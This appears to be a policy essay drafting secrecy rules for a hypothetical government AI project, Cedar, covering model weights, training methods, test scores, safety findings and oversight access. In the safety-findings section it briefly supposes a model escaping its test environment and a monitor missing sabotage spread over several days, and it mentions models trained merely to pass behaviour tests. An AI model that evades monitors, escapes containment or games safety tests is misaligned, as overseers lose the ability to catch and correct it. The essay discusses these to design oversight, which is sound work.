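A model's weights are one set of files, so Cedar can count the copies, keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers. Nobody else will arrive at the same weights independently, because even a second training run with the same method produces different numbers. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole result of the training at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 kinds of attack on weights and five levels of security against them. Cedar could publish which level it aims to meet without revealing how.

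The defense manual's examples support classifying the weights as Top Secret and a single method as Secret. The manual lists the release of state-of-the-art scientific or technological developments "vital to national security" under Top Secret, and the compromise of "significant" ones under Secret.

Most doctors, teachers and civil servants have no clearance, but they could still use a model with Top Secret weights, because a person who types a question never sees the weights. The line covers only the files, so Cedar can offer the public a service that uses the model while guarding the machines that run it.

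Another objection is Aschenbrenner's point that today's weights will soon be obsolete. That is right about the advantage over a rival state, which wants the newest model, but less right about terrorists, because a model that can help them make a weapon helps them just as much after a better one appears. The danger from an old model ends only when anyone can download a model that does the same thing.

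Five years is generous on either view, but it does little harm here because outsiders can judge Cedar from its test results and incident reports, and few would need the weights. The line should include a remark telling the official to review it when a downloadable model matches the Cedar model on tests of dangerous capabilities. Even after that, the ordinary review before public release could keep the weights private on other grounds, such as export control.

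### Training methods

A training method can be as short as "start with the hardest tenth of the data", to give an invented example. An engineer can memorize it and leave the building without setting off an alarm. Like other facts of nature, it can't be changed after a leak, and a researcher in Paris or Beijing may discover it independently.

All this suggests that methods are poor candidates for classification. Aschenbrenner's argument for classifying them anyway is that a rival could use them to build the next model. A method that identifies the right design is also worth protecting, even if only briefly.

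Secrecy about methods also harms the project itself. If only 50 of Cedar's 2,000 researchers are allowed to know a method, the other 1,950 can't improve it or notice that it causes a safety problem. But a leak through careless talk is far more likely if all 2,000 know it.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an arms control deal between the United States and China. The two countries would show each other all their AI research, including training code and model designs, and then discuss what to ban. If the deal worked, neither side would have to fear a hidden breakthrough. Cedar's guide can't assume such a deal, because disclosing the methods without one would give away the lead and get nothing in return. But the guide could say that the lines on methods end if a treaty requires it, so that the project doesn't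 have to renegotiate its own secrecy rules afterwards.

The guide classifies a method only if the method is unpublished and at least halves the computing needed. The classification expires after two years.

### Why 24 months and not 25 years

The two-year term comes from the lead-time calculation, which needs an estimate of how long a rival would take to reach Cedar's level without help. The closest public evidence for that estimate is how far other models are behind the best American ones.

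*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. On hacking tests, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models of every kind have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

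If a training method would cut a rival's remaining time by a third, and would help evenly throughout the work, each month it stays secret delays the rival by about ten days, until the rival catches up.

| Measure of the lag | Months the rival needs unaided | Months with the method from the start | Longest delay from secrecy, in months | How many times longer 25 years is than the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
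| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 average | 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75 |
| Best open-weight model on hacking tests | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 43 |
| Chinese models, longest gap since 2023 | 14 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 21 |

In every row, the rival reaches Cedar's present level within 14 months. A 25-year term would keep restricting the method for more than 23 years after that.

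These lags probably understate how long a rival would need. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The published figures are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The calculation needs the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader gains two points a month on some test, the follower gains one, and they are six points apart. The leader passed the follower's current level three months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's. If American developers have recently doubled their pace and others haven't, an official should roughly double the lags in the table.

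Cedar's models might also be further ahead than any model in these comparisons, because the comparisons cover publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The measurements are rough. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index, but Epoch AI also finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The difference may arise partly because scores jump when new models are released, so the lag depends a good deal on the month in which it is measured.

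The pace of general progress provides another check. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, prices halve in a little over three months and fall tenfold in about 11 months. A secret that halves Cedar's costs is therefore worth about three months of everyone's ordinary progress. This is only a loose guide to the value of training methods, since prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept thinner margins.

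A two-year term would cover a seven-month lag even if the lag doubled, with ten months to spare, but it would not cover a doubled 14-month lag. The main argument for a longer term is that a good method stays useful. A rival that catches up with Cedar's 2027 model by other means might still use the method to build its 2030 model faster. An official who sees this happening can extend the term. It is better to require officials to justify an extension every two years than to rely on somebody remembering to shorten a 25-year term.

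The long classification period does suit the entry on biological and chemical weapons. The worry there is amateurs and small groups, who won't catch up with the leading laboratories in seven months, and the biology will be the same in 2052. Any fact a model derives about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which has no end date.

### Test scores and forecasts

From a test score, a rival can learn that a level of ability is reachable, and perhaps that it should hurry. The public can learn what is coming, and Congress can decide whether to regulate it. For most inventions, an official could give more weight to what a rival would learn, because the public can wait until the product appears. But an AI model can be in use inside the project for months before anyone outside hears of it, and may be helping to build its successor during that time. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*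 that oversight "either happens or doesn't" in the interval between an internal advance and its disclosure.

The guide therefore keeps general scores Secret for only 90 days. The 90 days start when most of Cedar's staff can use the model, a date that METR found useful for comparing unreleased models with public ones. If they started at public release, the project could keep a score secret indefinitely by never releasing the model.

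METR's work at Anthropic shows what happens when outsiders can't see facts about progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

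Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An official deciding how long to keep a training method classified would want those estimates of algorithmic progress more than almost anything else.

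On the benchmark data alone, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, and other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The past year would have been almost ordinary at 1.1, but at 2.9 the company would have made nearly three years of progress in one, and a legislator might well want to act at once. METR chose a figure near the middle partly because of evidence that nobody else can check, so readers can't narrow the range themselves.

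The company's reason has some merit, because a rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had removed, and how, could skip many failed experiments. But secrecy also made it harder to notice when a description was generous to the company. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of that report was just under a twofold speedup, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the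 public version had little basis for judging whether they had.

Cedar's lines on efficiency and forecasts are the weakest part of the draft, because they would withhold much the same evidence, with criminal penalties for anyone who disclosed it. The open wording helps somewhat by allowing Cedar to state its overall yearly gain and its range of forecast dates. A rival who read "Our training became about three times as efficient this year" would learn that progress is quick but not how to achieve it. The public would still have to trust the number, so the draft also needs a rule that lets somebody independent check it.

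The other hard case is what to say openly about weapons. Cedar should admit when a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because otherwise hospitals, vaccine makers and Congress can't prepare. The admission tells terrorists which model to steal, but they would probably try a powerful model anyway, and the guide keeps the useful details Top Secret.

### Safety findings

Methods for making AI models behave as intended, and for detecting when they don't, help everyone who builds models, including rivals. Although helping rivals is a reason for secrecy with most technologies, here it is closer to a reason for openness, because an accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans too.

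Openness would also improve the methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on judgments they cannot examine. For instance, companies report how well their models do on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to pass those tests. More researchers would catch such mistakes if they could see how the developers trained and tested the models.

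The argument for secrecy is that a safety finding can also serve as instructions. The finding "Our monitor misses sabotage that a model spreads over several days" warns other developers, but an attacker, or a model that reads it, could use it as a plan. The guide therefore separates the account of a failure from any trick that still works. Cedar may disclose that a model escaped its test environment, what it did outside, and that the monitor missed it. The exact steps stay Secret until Cedar replaces the monitor or 12 months pass, whichever comes first. Without the 12-month limit, a project that never fixed the weakness could keep it secret indefinitely.

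One published review suggests that developers can tolerate this much openness. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. The comparison with METR's study of research speed is imperfect, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal.

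A method can fit two lines of the guide at once. If a technique makes a model more honest and also halves the computing it needs, the line on instructions makes it unclassified and the line on training methods makes it Secret. The guide needs a remark on which line applies. It should be the unclassified one, because otherwise the project would have an excuse to classify most of its safety work. The official could still make a written exception for a technique whose savings in computing far outweigh its benefit to safety.

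Marking an incident report unclassified doesn't publish it. The law or order that creates Cedar should therefore require a public account of each serious failure within 30 days.

### Who signs the guide

Cedar would involve at least the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the NSA, and no defense official has authority over the Energy Department. So the President should designate Cedar's director as an original classification authority at the Top Secret level, with responsibility for the whole project. The director then signs a core guide containing the lines in the table. Each agency writes an annex for its own facts, such as how the army uses a Cedar model, but may not change the classification level of a core fact. If an agency objects to a line in the core guide and the director won't change it, the National Security Advisor decides within 30 days.

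The director can't decide everything. Another official, at the Energy Department, rules on Restricted Data, so the guide must send any nuclear fact there.

Two deputies, one for research and one for security, could also hold original classification authority. A larger group would risk inconsistent decisions, and a smaller one would delay decisions about new discoveries. Because all three officials run the project, they would have an interest in hiding its failures, and outsiders could seldom prove that this was why something was classified. The draft therefore bars anyone at Cedar from classifying any part of an incident report until the project's inspector general has read the report and agreed in writing.

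### Thresholds that move

Cedar will build many small models that need no protection. A fixed limit on computing power is the simplest way to separate them from the important ones. De Mooy notes that an earlier federal threshold and California's SB 1047 bill both used 10²⁶ training operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. Staff can calculate how many operations a model will need before training starts. But a team can plan a run that stays just under the limit, and the limit would become outdated, as the NSA's limit of 21 qubits did.

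The draft uses 10²⁶ operations only as an early warning. Once a model exists, the lines on weights and scores apply if it beats the best open-weight model on a published set of tests. This threshold rises automatically as open models improve, but it depends on good tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get most of the answers right. The official has to replace tests before they saturate. "Model" should also include a group of models that work together with shared tools, because De Mooy points out that important abilities increasingly come from such combinations.

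The threshold for methods has a different weakness. Ten methods that each save 10 percent of the computing would together reduce it to about 35 percent of the original (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), though none of them alone comes close to the halving that the guide requires. The table therefore has a separate line for the full list of methods in a training run, which is a case of classification by compilation.

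Cedar should publish all these thresholds, so that a company or university can tell in advance when its contract work will become secret. When a threshold rises, the change should apply to old documents as well as new ones.

### Review every six months

The official reviews the whole core guide every six months, so an obsolete line stays in force for about three months on average. If reviews were five years apart, rivals would have made up a seven-month lag eight times before each one.

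At each review, two researchers from outside the project compare every classified method with what others have published. The official must also reconsider a line of the guide within 30 days if a publication appears to describe a method the line covers. After each review, Cedar reports how many facts it opened, closed or extended.

### What the models write

Cedar's models will produce far more text than its staff will. The draft classifies a model's answer by what the answer reveals, regardless of which model produced it. A soup recipe is unclassified even if a model with Top Secret weights generated it. A new training method falls under the draft's line on methods, whether it came from a researcher or a model.

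Nobody can review thousands of research notes a day, so a trained person marks a note's classification only when someone wants to take it out of the secure system. If the note contains something the guide doesn't cover, an official decides whether it's classified, because an AI model can't hold classification authority. The project shouldn't mark everything in the system Secret for convenience, since people would then copy that marking into ordinary documents.

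The guide needs a separate line for very large collections of the model's answers. No single answer reveals anything secret, but a rival could use millions of them to train an imitation of the model. The line should state how large and varied a collection must be to make a useful imitation, which the official will have to find out by experiment.

A model trained on classified documents takes the highest level, the latest declassification date and every access restriction of anything in its training data. One document that is secret for 25 years makes the whole model secret for at least 25 years, and one containing Restricted Data removes the model's declassification date. Cedar therefore trains its main models without classified data and keeps any copies trained on such data separate. Often it can avoid training on secret documents by letting a model look them up when needed, which keeps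 them out of the weights. People must treat answers from a copy trained on classified data as classified at that copy's level until a reviewer has checked them.

### Access for Congress and outside evaluators

A fact can be too sensitive to publish and still safe to show to legislators. Anthropic and a committee of the British House of Commons disagreed about this in December 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee METR's unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the case for withholding material from publication did not rule out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one within a week.

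A private company can refuse such a request unless a law compels it. A government project shouldn't be able to, and the draft has these rules:

- The leaders of the congressional committees that oversee Cedar, and their cleared staff, receive test scores, efficiency figures and forecasts within seven days of the director.
- At least two outside groups with clearances evaluate the project each year. Congress's auditors choose and pay them.
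- Evaluators may publish their conclusions with the range of uncertainty, say which conclusions depend on classified evidence, and describe the kind of evidence.
- Cedar may ask for redactions, but a reviewer outside the project settles disputes within 30 days.
- If Cedar cancels a planned check, it must tell the committees why.

METR already had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and the rule about who chooses the evaluators responds to that problem.

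Giving more people access means more people could leak. But two evaluation teams and a few dozen legislators and staff would be a small addition to a project of thousands. They also need the figures on progress much more often than the methods behind them. When a question does require knowing a method, evaluators can read about the method in Cedar's own secure rooms.

The public should get statistics at least once a year. De Mooy proposes this for the government's reviews of private models, along with a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress if the reviewing body fails to report. Cedar could adopt both measures.

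### Challenges from staff

Test scores are classified for 90 days, so challenging that classification would achieve almost nothing if officials took the ordinary 60 days to answer. Cedar's officials should answer within 14 days. If they miss the deadline or reject the challenge, it goes to a panel of three, including at least one person from outside the project, and the panel decides within another 14 days. The fact stays classified in the meantime, and staff keep their right to appeal to ISCAP.

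A challenger who thinks a fact is already public only has to attach the publication. The official then has to explain what the classified version would add. Someone who suspects Cedar has classified a failure in order to hide it can go straight to the inspector general, without first raising the matter with the managers responsible.
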